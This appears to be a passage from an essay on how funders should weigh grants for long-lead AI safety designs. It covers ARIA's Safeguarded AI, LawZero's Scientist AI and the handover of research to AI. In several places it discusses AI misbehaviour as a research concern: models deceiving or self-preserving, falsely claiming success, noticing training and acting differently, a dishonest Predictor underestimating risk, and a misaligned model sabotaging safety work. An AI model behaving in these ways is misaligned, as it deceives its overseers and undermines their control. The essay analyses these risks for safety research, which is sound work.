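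This assumes that follow-on funding still costs 50 units. It might cost much less if AI does most of the remaining work, though computing power could become so scarce that the cost does not fall at all. With a tenfold discount, the grant breaks even if the follow-on funding costs about 13 units, or $6.5 million. A funder who expects handover should therefore re-estimate both the time and the cost of finishing the design.

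### What AI has proved

AI is already very fast at the parts of research that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages and took months to check. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project, expected to take several years, to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every step. Claude translated it in 11 days, working largely on its own, and produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

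If the human project had taken three years, Claude would have been about a hundred times as fast. But mathematicians had already found a proof and spent years developing ways to encode it, and the theorem fits on one line. New mathematics might be a better comparison for a long-lead design. Anthropic also reports that Claude found a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. After its first 650 ideas failed, a researcher asked it to try again, and about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half, testing ideas numerically and reviewing one another's proofs. After that the researcher mostly sent encouragement, which seems to have helped Claude get past its early doubts about making progress.

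Verifying real software has also become much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The project began from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, including those a fuzz test never tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that programs started from 239 places in the code would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. The guarantees cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model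 of one type of processor running Linux.

A whole operating system is harder to verify because different parts of it run at the same time and interfere with one another. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system with a core of 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, roughly 240 for each line of code, but nobody has to read it because a proof checker can check it automatically.

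This is encouraging for the verifier in guaranteed safe AI. If writing proofs like these took up two years of a design's lead time, a funder could reasonably expect AI to reduce that to weeks.

### Choosing what to prove

In the libraries project, the fuzz tests already defined what to prove. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes this approach in OSS-Verify, a verification project of this kind, where the test serves as the specification. Some tests check only for crashes, while others check more useful properties, such as whether compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. The proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each, need almost no human review, but people still have to make sure that the theorem expresses what they intended and that the model of the machine matches real machines. *Pre-QED* also questions whether tests written for fuzzing are a good basis for verification.

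The machine model that a proof relies on can be wrong. The xv6 work uncovered a bug in its formal model of the processor, as well as 11 bugs in the operating system. The researchers also stress that they proved one precise theorem, which is narrower than showing that xv6 has no bugs.

People who use AI for verification commercially have found the same division of labour. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human effort went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a full cryptographic protocol can take a thousand lines to specify. Displaying each formal statement beside an English version made the review much easier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and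 the choice of assumptions. Their company sells verification services and benefits if customers believe this, but Succinct's experience was similar.

AI is also improving at specification. On short programming exercises that are free of contradictions, Claude can now write the formal specification, the program and the proof, and nearly always gets all three right. That is far more accurate than the translations into a planning language that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* tested. But keeping a person's interests safe is harder to specify than an exercise such as sorting a list, because there is no agreed answer for what it means. A specification can also be correct about each step and still miss what people wanted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead AI agents to complete their tasks safely.

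A specification for a DNA synthesiser falls between these cases. AI could speed up biologists' work considerably by searching for sequences that the specification wrongly allows, but the biologists would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous.

### How well AI does open-ended research

In most of agent foundations and much of Scientist AI, nobody knows yet what a good answer looks like. AI is weaker at this kind of research, though the evidence is more limited and goes out of date quickly.

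*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test of frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, but the test is closer to a handover than most because the agents received questions that people already thought worth asking.

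*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could invent a training method. The test compared the AI's inventions with a recent human method that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Owen and Bye also warn that AI will claim success it has not achieved. This is a particular problem when handing over research in fields where no proof checker or clear measurement would expose the false claim.

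AI does much better when it is given a well-defined problem and asked to choose the experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, using a separate AI to write the code so that programming skill did not affect the result. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did.

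That advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend continues, it would double four times during a one-year grant, and anything a funder concludes today about AI's research judgement could be out of date by the final report. But when Sherburn measured the quality of the final results instead, improvement was much slower, with a doubling every 14.6 months and no recent acceleration.

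In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the newest, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For now, handing research over to AI would probably work best after people have turned a vague question into a problem with a clear test of success. Nobody yet knows how well AI would continue a safety design from that point, because the published tests used other kinds of research.

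### Which tasks a grant should buy

The argument for leaving research for AI systems to finish justifies funding a narrower set of tasks than long-lead researchers might choose for themselves. A funder should pay for work that AI will not speed up much, or that people need in order to direct and check what AI does. Long proofs, large software tools and polished prototypes can mostly be left for AI systems.

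For guaranteed safe AI, the three researchers with $500,000 could spend their year on the specification for one kind of DNA synthesiser. They would work with biologists, collect examples that the specification must allow or reject, and record the disputed cases. They should not spend the year writing a faster verifier. A small demonstration might be worth a month of engineering if it would persuade a manufacturer to take the idea seriously.

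For Scientist AI, a grant could pay for tests that distinguish an honest predictor from one that makes self-fulfilling predictions. AI systems could later use these tests to evaluate thousands of training methods. If nobody writes the tests first, an AI might produce a Predictor that looks accurate but that people have no good way to check for safety.

Nesov's argument is strongest for agent foundations. Even in one year, a team might be able to state one of the field's problems precisely. For the program choosing between $5 and $10, the team could list what a satisfactory account of "what would happen if I did something else" must achieve, along with cases where the obvious accounts fail. An AI could start from that list, and people could use it to judge the AI's answer. But finding the right list may be most of the problem, in which case the year may produce nothing that AI can use.

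Whatever the design, the team should write down which approaches failed and why. Papers often leave this out, and AI researchers might otherwise repeat the mistakes. The team should also spend a little of the grant testing the handover, by giving its problem statement to the best available model after nine months. If the model makes real progress, the funder learns something about the remaining lead time that no forecast could have provided. If the model solves the wrong problem, the team has three months to find out what was unclear in the statement.

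## What two large programmes learned: Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

Two of the long-lead designs described at the start have attracted large sums, and their funding histories show what happens when AI advances during the research. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, its programme on guaranteed safe AI. LawZero began work on Scientist AI with about US$30 million and now has a commitment of up to C$300 million.

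Both programmes are far larger than an exploratory grant. LawZero's launch funding alone was 60 times the $500,000 in the worked example, and more than the example's $25 million of follow-on funding. But the money came in stages, so the funders had chances to continue, change course or stop.

### ARIA's original plan

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the programme and directed it until 2026. His successor, Nora Ammann, recalls two original aims in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026. The first was for ARIA to show that leading AI systems could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was for that demonstration to help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which blocks any output that does not pass a formal safety check.

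The plan had three parts. In the first, researchers would build mathematical languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. In the second, one non-profit would receive £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, to develop machine-learning systems that would use those tools. In the third, teams would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials.

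ARIA held back the £18 million while it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to its page of funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*. The winner would also have to meet high standards of governance and security.

### Cancelling the £18 million stage

ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before the full proposals were due. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he had expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now expected general-purpose models to soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default". A dedicated team therefore looked much less useful, and he thought ARIA would probably end up rejecting every proposal.

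An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on that forecast. Suppose the abilities would be worth £40 million to the programme if nobody else supplied them, and the award would be worth nothing if general models did. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the award has a net value of:

0.8 × 40 − 18 = £14 million

If the chance is 80 per cent, the net value is −£10 million. The award breaks even at 55 per cent. In the earlier calculations, fast AI progress was a reason research might finish too late, but here it made part of the research unnecessary.

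Dalrymple's forecast looks right so far for writing proofs, since people verified the libraries and the small operating system with AI's help in 2026. But the award would also have placed the machine-learning work with a well-governed non-profit, and the general models that replace it come mostly from companies whose priorities ARIA cannot set. Ammann accepts that the programme's gains from AI still depend on how aligned and reliable these models are. One of her open questions is whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

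ARIA would have learned the news that settled the matter even if it had never paid anyone to write a proposal, so in Fisher and Hanemann's terms this was independent learning. The proposal stage was still useful because it let ARIA postpone the large commitment until the news arrived. If ARIA had signed a contract for the full £18 million in 2024, it might have spent much of it on abilities that were about to become widely available.

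ARIA also almost did not use its right to stop. Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late. He happened to mention to two colleagues that it would probably produce no winner, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. The chief executive agreed when they called him.

### Verification tools and cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It had designed them mainly for controlling physical systems such as power grids, and widened them to cover software, computer hardware and the auditing of groups of AI agents. Ammann describes a database where AI agents would store programs, specifications and proofs. The database could reject any new entry that came without a valid proof, so many agents could work in parallel without anyone having to trust them. Other teams are developing ways for people to examine the specifications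 and assumptions behind the proofs.

The same advance in AI that made one part of the plan redundant made another more valuable, because more capable agents can do more with good tools. A funder who responded to shorter timelines by cutting every part of the programme equally would have cut the part that had become more valuable.

ARIA also changed the programme's applications, dropping the second phase it had planned for physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. According to its main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency let first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

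Dalrymple gave two reasons for concentrating on areas such as this: the programme has to have an effect sooner if AI is going to change society sooner, and people get feedback much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that help people oversee research done by AI. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure, such as water systems and air traffic control, whose parts were once connected by dedicated wires and now connect over the internet.

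HACMS, a US defence research programme, was an encouraging precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, the proofs took far too much labour to use widely. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive, which may have made the turn to cybersecurity easier.

In the current funding call, teams build a piece of security-critical software and prove its main security properties in eight-week cycles, while a separate partner attacks the results. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them.

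### Whether the original safety aim survived

ARIA says its core mission is still to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI. In 2024, however, the toolkit was meant to serve the more ambitious goal of changing how companies deploy powerful AI. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now focuses on making society more resilient instead.

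ARIA wanted to demonstrate a way to offer powerful models that is much safer than an ordinary chat service. It now says that fast progress disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If developers offer such models openly, a gatekeeper has to replace a service that customers already use, which is harder than setting the rules before the service exists.

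A gatekeeper would limit what a powerful AI can do, whereas a verified firewall limits what an attacker can do to one system. If a company built a misaligned model, the firewall might stop it from breaking into a power station, but would not stop it from deceiving the company's staff or sabotaging its safety research. The change therefore mostly replaced the original aim with a more achievable one. That may have been the right decision, but a funder should not count the new programme's successes as progress towards gatekeepers unless gatekeepers would use the same components.

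The theory teams are still working on general languages for the three parts of guaranteed safe AI: world models, specifications (such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing), and evidence that a system meets its specifications. If governments wanted gatekeepers later, perhaps after a serious accident, some of the groundwork would exist. Ammann also hopes that working examples will change what people in AI safety and standards bodies believe is achievable.

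The tools might also shorten timelines. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models on them, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than an ordinary software test. He calls this a win-win, since better models would then make the tools more valuable. But models that reason better might also speed up AI research in general, and a funder worried about short timelines should treat that as a drawback.

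### LawZero's funding

LawZero is still pursuing its original design, with much more money. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says it was founded in response to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in leading models. It raised an initial US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. The grant brought its total funding to US$35 million, according to The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network*, which names the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy among the other donors. The Canadian government then promised to back LawZero, which could not yet say how much it was seeking.

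Canada and Germany announced their joint funding for LawZero on 16 September 2026. LawZero (2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, though some news reports gave the full sum as though LawZero already had it. At about C$1.40 to the US dollar, C$300 million is about US$214 million, or six times everything LawZero had raised before.

The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said investing in "homegrown innovation" would strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity and help build the next generation of AI safely.

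### How the Predictor would learn

LawZero's main technical result between its launch and its government funding was *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which it announced in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe a way to train the Predictor and argue that the training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

Training would begin with a new network, because the argument covers only a Predictor that has learned from contextualized data, and existing language models learned from ordinary text. A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that might account for each record in the data. If the record is that a chemist called a compound toxic, one suggestion must be that the compound *is* toxic. The Predictor estimates how likely each suggestion is, and training improves those estimates.

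If the compound is toxic, that single fact explains many papers, warnings and laboratory reports. Treating it as true is simpler than learning separately who makes the claim and when. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn facts that nobody in the data observed directly, because training pushes it towards simple explanations.

The Predictor is trained to give the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of hypotheses, favouring simpler ones, and updating on the dataset by Bayes' rule. Its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is zero only if all its answers match the ideal reasoner's.

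Consequence invariance also restricts how developers choose between saved versions of the network. They must not compare how well the versions forecast in use, since that could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true. They may add post-release events to the dataset, but only for a new training run.

The guardrail also covers the Predictor's own answers. Before releasing one, the surrounding code queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise that probability by a set factor or more, the code withholds it. With a factor of 1.5, the code would block an answer that raised the probability of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The check works only if the Predictor estimates the harm honestly, so the safety argument focuses on what would happen if it did not.

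### Why coordinated deception should be rare

To cause serious harm, a dishonest Predictor would have to underestimate risk repeatedly, in the right places, while staying accurate enough elsewhere to keep its loss low. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in training selects for them.

Their proof compares Predictors that have about the same loss. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a limit set by the designers. Suppose that before training, at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of loss, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. This limit holds at every step of training, so the guarantee would apply even before the Predictor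 matched the ideal reasoner's answers.

These figures are illustrative, and the argument is only as strong as the reasons for believing that the share and the multiplier are both small.

For the share, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually drives healthy users into a mental-health crisis. A Predictor acting as its guardrail would have to wrongly approve about 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is:

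0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Without it, though, the share could be enormously larger. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot about slow psychological manipulation that the ideal reasoner does not share. Each such Predictor could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so the share would be at least one in 1,000 however many users there were. If training might multiply that share by ten, the theorem would allow a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if networks could easily make the harmful errors without much change in their loss.

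They explain why the multiplier should be small using the example of a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's published forecasts affect the odds of each move. To steer the counter to 5 from anywhere, a Predictor would have to push it right from both 3 and −3. But a Predictor that treats equally likely futures alike must treat mirror-image positions alike. If it pushes right from 3, it has to push left from −3, so it cannot always steer towards 5.

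It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The real training method would also give weaker protection than this example suggests, because it must not favour a Predictor over its mirror image but could still produce one that leans to one side by accident. Outside a toy example, the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

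They suggest testing the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by searching hard for them among Predictors with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but it could still be false if the search found none. Drawing untrained networks at random would not help much, because almost none would have a loss as low as a trained Predictor's.

### What the argument leaves open

Even a Predictor that matched the ideal reasoner perfectly might be unsafe, because answers that each pass the guardrail could still add up to something harmful. If 500 answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise by a factor of about 145. Bengio and colleagues assume that the total stays within the designers' limit, and say that anyone using the system would have to show this for each case.

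Someone also has to specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining it well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and training does not optimise the Predictor against it.

The argument also assumes that the dataset contains enough information and that nobody has selected it to steer the Predictor. Factual statements must keep their intended meaning even in subjects where almost all the evidence is what people have said. The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or several Predictors affecting one another.

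A larger system is not safe just because the Predictor is one of its parts. Bengio and colleagues state that people could use the Predictor inside an agent. If the Predictor were a guardrail on an untrusted agent, for example, the whole system would pursue goals even though the Predictor had none. The paper leaves the safety of that combined system to future work.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as a current research direction. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, lists guardrail use as a near-term goal and agent use as a longer-term one. Companies mostly want agents, so they would be most attracted to the version of Scientist AI that the theorem covers least.

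### Experimental results

The safety paper contains no experiments. The one experimental study on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether existing language models notice interference with their own internal activity. While a model processed a particular sentence, the researchers blanked out some of its activity or added random noise to it, then asked the model to identify that sentence. They tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy.

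Developers have used similar disturbances during training, so a model that notices them might be able to tell that it is in training and behave differently. That would matter for the safety of present systems. But the study did not train a Predictor or use contextualized data, so it does not test Scientist AI or show whether LawZero's method makes an AI more honest.

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. Researchers could continue training an existing language model with the new objective and data. The theorem would not apply to the resulting model, but the experiment could show whether the method improves honesty or reasoning. It would also cost much less than training from scratch, which Wiblin notes would be expensive at full scale. Researchers could also ask paired questions, one about whether a claim is true and the other about whether a particular person made it, to check whether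 the Predictor distinguishes the two.

LawZero's first 15 months therefore produced a much clearer account of what has to be true for Scientist AI to be safe. This should please a funder who wanted a formal argument, but it does not yet show whether the method works in even a small network.

### What large commitments reveal about a design

The C$300 million from two governments is weak evidence that Scientist AI will work, because governments also care about domestic research and computing, and might back a famous scientist whose design later fails. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Bengio for its podcast, introduces him as the most cited living scientist in any field. His citations are a reason to take his ideas seriously, but he would have just as many if this idea turned out to be wrong.

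If governments would make a commitment like this to 30 per cent of the designs that work and 25 per cent of those that do not, someone who gave the design a 10 per cent chance of working should raise it to only about 12 per cent after learning of the commitment.

A small, cheap experiment can provide better evidence than a very expensive commitment. Suppose a modest network trained in the new way answers truthfully where an ordinary one repeats popular falsehoods. If 60 per cent of working designs and 10 per cent of failing ones would pass that test, a pass should raise the estimated chance that the design works from 10 to 40 per cent. These percentages are also illustrative.

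The money does let LawZero run larger tests, and perhaps run them sooner, which improves the design's chance of being ready in time. It also makes another $500,000 for LawZero much less important. That sum might do more good with an independent group looking for the kind of shared blind spot described above, since LawZero's staff have more reason to hope that nobody finds one.

Similarly, ARIA's £59 million in funding did not show whether guaranteed safe AI would work. Neither did the cancellation, because Dalrymple expected other people to build the missing part. The lower hopes for international agreement are a bigger problem for the original design, but they affect whether anyone would use it rather than whether it would work.

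### How far two cases can guide a small funder

Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI are easy to study because they became large. Grants that ended after a disappointing year usually leave much less of a public record. The histories told here therefore don't show whether these programmes were two successes among 20 small projects or among 2,000, which matters a great deal to a funder choosing an exploratory grant. Well-known researchers also led both programmes from the beginning. The three researchers in the worked example might produce an equally good result and have far more trouble funding the next stage.

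The two cases are not fully independent either, since Bengio and colleagues thank ARIA among the organisations that supported their paper. Safeguarded AI runs until the end of 2027, and LawZero has only just received its large commitment, so it is too early to tell from either whether a long-lead design will be ready before the deadline or whether a leading developer will adopt it.

Nobody can know what the £18 million would have produced at a non-profit had ARIA decided differently. A small funder would learn more from a complete list of one organisation's exploratory grants, including the failures, with what each team found and whether the result changed what the organisation did next.

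## What small grants cost and how to make them informative

Besides the money, a $500,000 grant takes up researchers' and grantmakers' time. The research might also do harm, and the funder might find it hard to stop paying for it.

### Whether money or people are scarcer

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion this year, and committed $352 million in August alone. It sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

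*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders expect to give this year. The figures are often guesses and overlap a little, but they total about $1.8 billion, compared with about $550 million in 2025. These funders have about 110 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $16 million. If staff time were divided in proportion to money, a $500,000 grant would get about eight working days.

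For the field as a whole, people are scarcer than money, as Forethought expected for short timelines. If good near-term projects cannot use another $500,000 this year, a funder gives up little by spending it on theory. Three experienced safety researchers who move to theory are much harder to replace. This favours grants that bring new people into the field. For example, Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

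Money can still be scarce for a particular team. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60 (UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Many of the others were probably weak, but a good theorist whose work few grantmakers can judge may go unfunded even when the field has more money than ever.

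### The cost of evaluators' time

Coefficient Giving's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) estimates that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually stay unspent for another year.

Suppose a grantmaker who awards $30 million a year spends ten days evaluating an unfamiliar theoretical proposal, delaying about $1.2 million of other grants. If a year's delay reduces those grants' value by a fifth, the evaluation costs $240,000, about half as much as the grant. For a grantmaker who awards $100 million a year, it costs $800,000, and the break-even value of *q*, the chance that a working design is ready in time and used, rises from 0.30 to about 0.35.

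The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the post that he doubted the shortage was so severe. He said he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who give away millions after a month or two of work. The post's author answered that some of those organisations want money from other sources, and that others could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The author also expected new staff to spend most of their time planning strategy and finding founders for new organisations, which takes much longer than judging applications. Coefficient Giving had already closed one open call to free up time for this work.

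Alexander's point matters for a small funder because a part-time evaluator who already knows the mathematics might need two days instead of ten, and might not be taking that time away from a $30 million portfolio.

### Research that helps the wrong projects

A theory of how agents plan could help someone build a better planner. The research could also do harm if a partial guarantee led a company to release a system that is still dangerous. If a year's research has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100 units, the expected harm is 2 units, twice the cost of the grant, and the break-even *q* rises to 0.36.

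A funder's right to stop a grant does not protect against harm from published results, because nobody can take them back. This risk is probably lower for most first-year theory, which is far from a usable system. Prototypes deserve more caution, because developers are more likely to adopt a safe training method if it is efficient, but an efficient method might also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

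### Whether stopping is easy

Some people argue for continuing safety research of doubtful value because stopping a programme is much easier than starting one. Others reply that stopping is often harder once people earn their living from the programme, especially if outsiders cannot judge the work.

Both are partly right. A funder can stop paying in a day, while a team that has broken up may take years to rebuild. But someone has to decide to stop, and by then researchers may have left other jobs, the grantmaker has vouched for them, and the people best able to say that the work is failing would lose their salaries. ARIA nearly let its £18 million selection continue even though it had no such team in place yet.

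The worked example shows how much this matters. With *q* at 0.5, the grant is worth 6.5 if the funder always stops after a discouraging result. Continuing after every discouraging result would cost another 37.5 on average. If *s* is the share of discouraging results after which the funder continues anyway, the grant is worth:

6.5 − 37.5*s*

This is negative once *s* passes about 17 per cent, so a funder who fails to stop one time in five should not make the grant.

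Programmes can also end for reasons unrelated to their results. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's first grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. In *The Alignment Project*, it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A team that produces a good result may no longer have the source of follow-on funding it expected.

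### What one year of work can reveal

With *q* at 0.5, follow-on funding is worthwhile only if the funder thinks the design has more than a 25 per cent chance of working. The funder's initial estimate is 10 per cent. The table uses illustrative probabilities to show how much different results might change that estimate.

| Result after a year | Probability if the design works | Probability if it does not | New estimate that it works |
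|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a central claim | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Counterexample to that claim | 5% | 25% | 2% |
| Neither | 65% | 70% | 9% |
| A simple prototype runs | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| A prototype passes a hard test set by outsiders | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| A clearer statement of the problem | 40% | 40% | 10% |

A proof deserves this much weight only if it covers more than an easy special case and its assumptions hold for real systems. In its 2025 guide to research areas, Coefficient Giving requires theorists to check that real neural networks do not commonly violate their claims. A counterexample can be more decisive than a proof, but sometimes it disproves only one version of a claim, and the team can repair the claim.

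If a year of work produces neither a proof nor a counterexample, the estimate hardly changes. The funder should still decline the follow-on funding, but has no grounds for telling other funders that the design has failed.

If an idea matures slowly, a year without a result may be mildly encouraging. Suppose that only 10 per cent of working designs would yield a proof in the first year, and 85 per cent would yield neither a proof nor a refutation. The estimated chance that the design works then rises from 10 to about 12 per cent after a year without either, because the design has survived attempts to refute it. But even a proof would raise the estimate only to 18 per cent, which is too low to justify the follow-on funding, so the funder should offer a longer grant or none.

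Prototypes are easy to overrate, since a competent team can often make a bad design work on a small problem. Funders can ask for more than a working prototype, as Coefficient Giving does in its rules for more transparent AI architectures. Applicants must plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small one, and investigate whether it is easier to interpret than existing models. Rewriting part of a network in plain language does not count as significant progress by itself. Applicants must also say how much computing power it would take to test whether the method works at all, and how much to test whether it can compete with existing methods.

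For research on estimating very rare misbehaviour, Coefficient Giving prefers settings where researchers can also measure the true rate by running the model many times. Comparing a prototype's estimates with that rate can show that they are wrong, while checking only that the prototype runs mostly shows that the team can write software.

A clearer statement of the problem says little about whether the design works, because a good team can describe a hopeless problem well. Its value comes from making a better test possible. Suppose nobody can yet test a design, and a $500,000 grant has a 30 per cent chance of producing a statement precise enough for a second grant like the one in the example. If *q* is still 0.5 at that point, the first grant is worth:

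0.3 × 6.5 − 1 = 0.95

If the extra year lowers *q* to 0.42, the value falls to about 0.2. When the deadline is near, spending a full year on clarification is worthwhile only if the statement has another use, such as giving AI researchers a starting point. A three-month grant for the same work would be easier to justify.

### How funders handle speculative proposals

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those invited to write a full proposal would normally get a decision about two months after submitting it. The call listed 21 research areas, chosen partly because the evaluators knew them. Proposed research had to study language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them.

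One of the 21 areas, "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", was for entirely new research agendas. Applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field where feedback is scarce. They had to explain how their work would prevent or avoid scheming if everything went well, and argue that its central problems were tractable. Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants of three or six months in this area, to pay for writing a fuller proposal, talking to advisers, looking for partners and, rarely, running a small pilot.

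It also set a high bar and encouraged applicants with other options to choose another area, partly because it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Lacking that expertise would seriously reduce a grant's option value. With *q* at 0.5, the grant in the worked example stops being worthwhile if failing designs look promising 24 per cent of the time instead of 10. An evaluator who cannot follow the argument could easily make that many mistakes.

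The Alignment Project is more neutral about speculative work. It has no preference between immediate and long-term effects, or between theory and experiment, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). But a proposal must meet all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and a team and budget likely to deliver. Feasibility includes clearly defined expected outcomes, which a theorist still looking for the right definition may be unable to supply. Even so, one of the first 60 grants went to LawZero for Scientist AI.

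Each shortlisted team worked with a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the proposal. The sponsor could not sit on the final panel, to prevent bias in the project's favour. A funder deciding on follow-on money would also benefit from keeping the people who help a project separate from those who judge it.

Competitions also use up applicants' time. If 800 teams each spent three days applying, the total would be nearly ten years of work. That is small compared with the few hundred years of research that the first round's £27 million could buy, but a fund offering only two or three grants could waste more research time than it pays for.

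Four Canadian projects in the same programme have terms close to those of an exploratory grant. Each receives one year of funding with a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One uses game theory to seek provable guarantees for groups of AI agents. Even a second year at the same rate would not pay for a full design, so these teams would need a larger funder later.

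Smaller funders sometimes give theoretical work more time. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) gave Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 to set up a laboratory on the foundations of decision theory and game theory for advanced AI agents. The amount is the same as in the worked example, but it is spread over several years. The longer period suits work that needs time to mature, but it gives the funder much less information to act on after the first year.

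| Funder and programme | Grant size | Duration |
|---|---|---|
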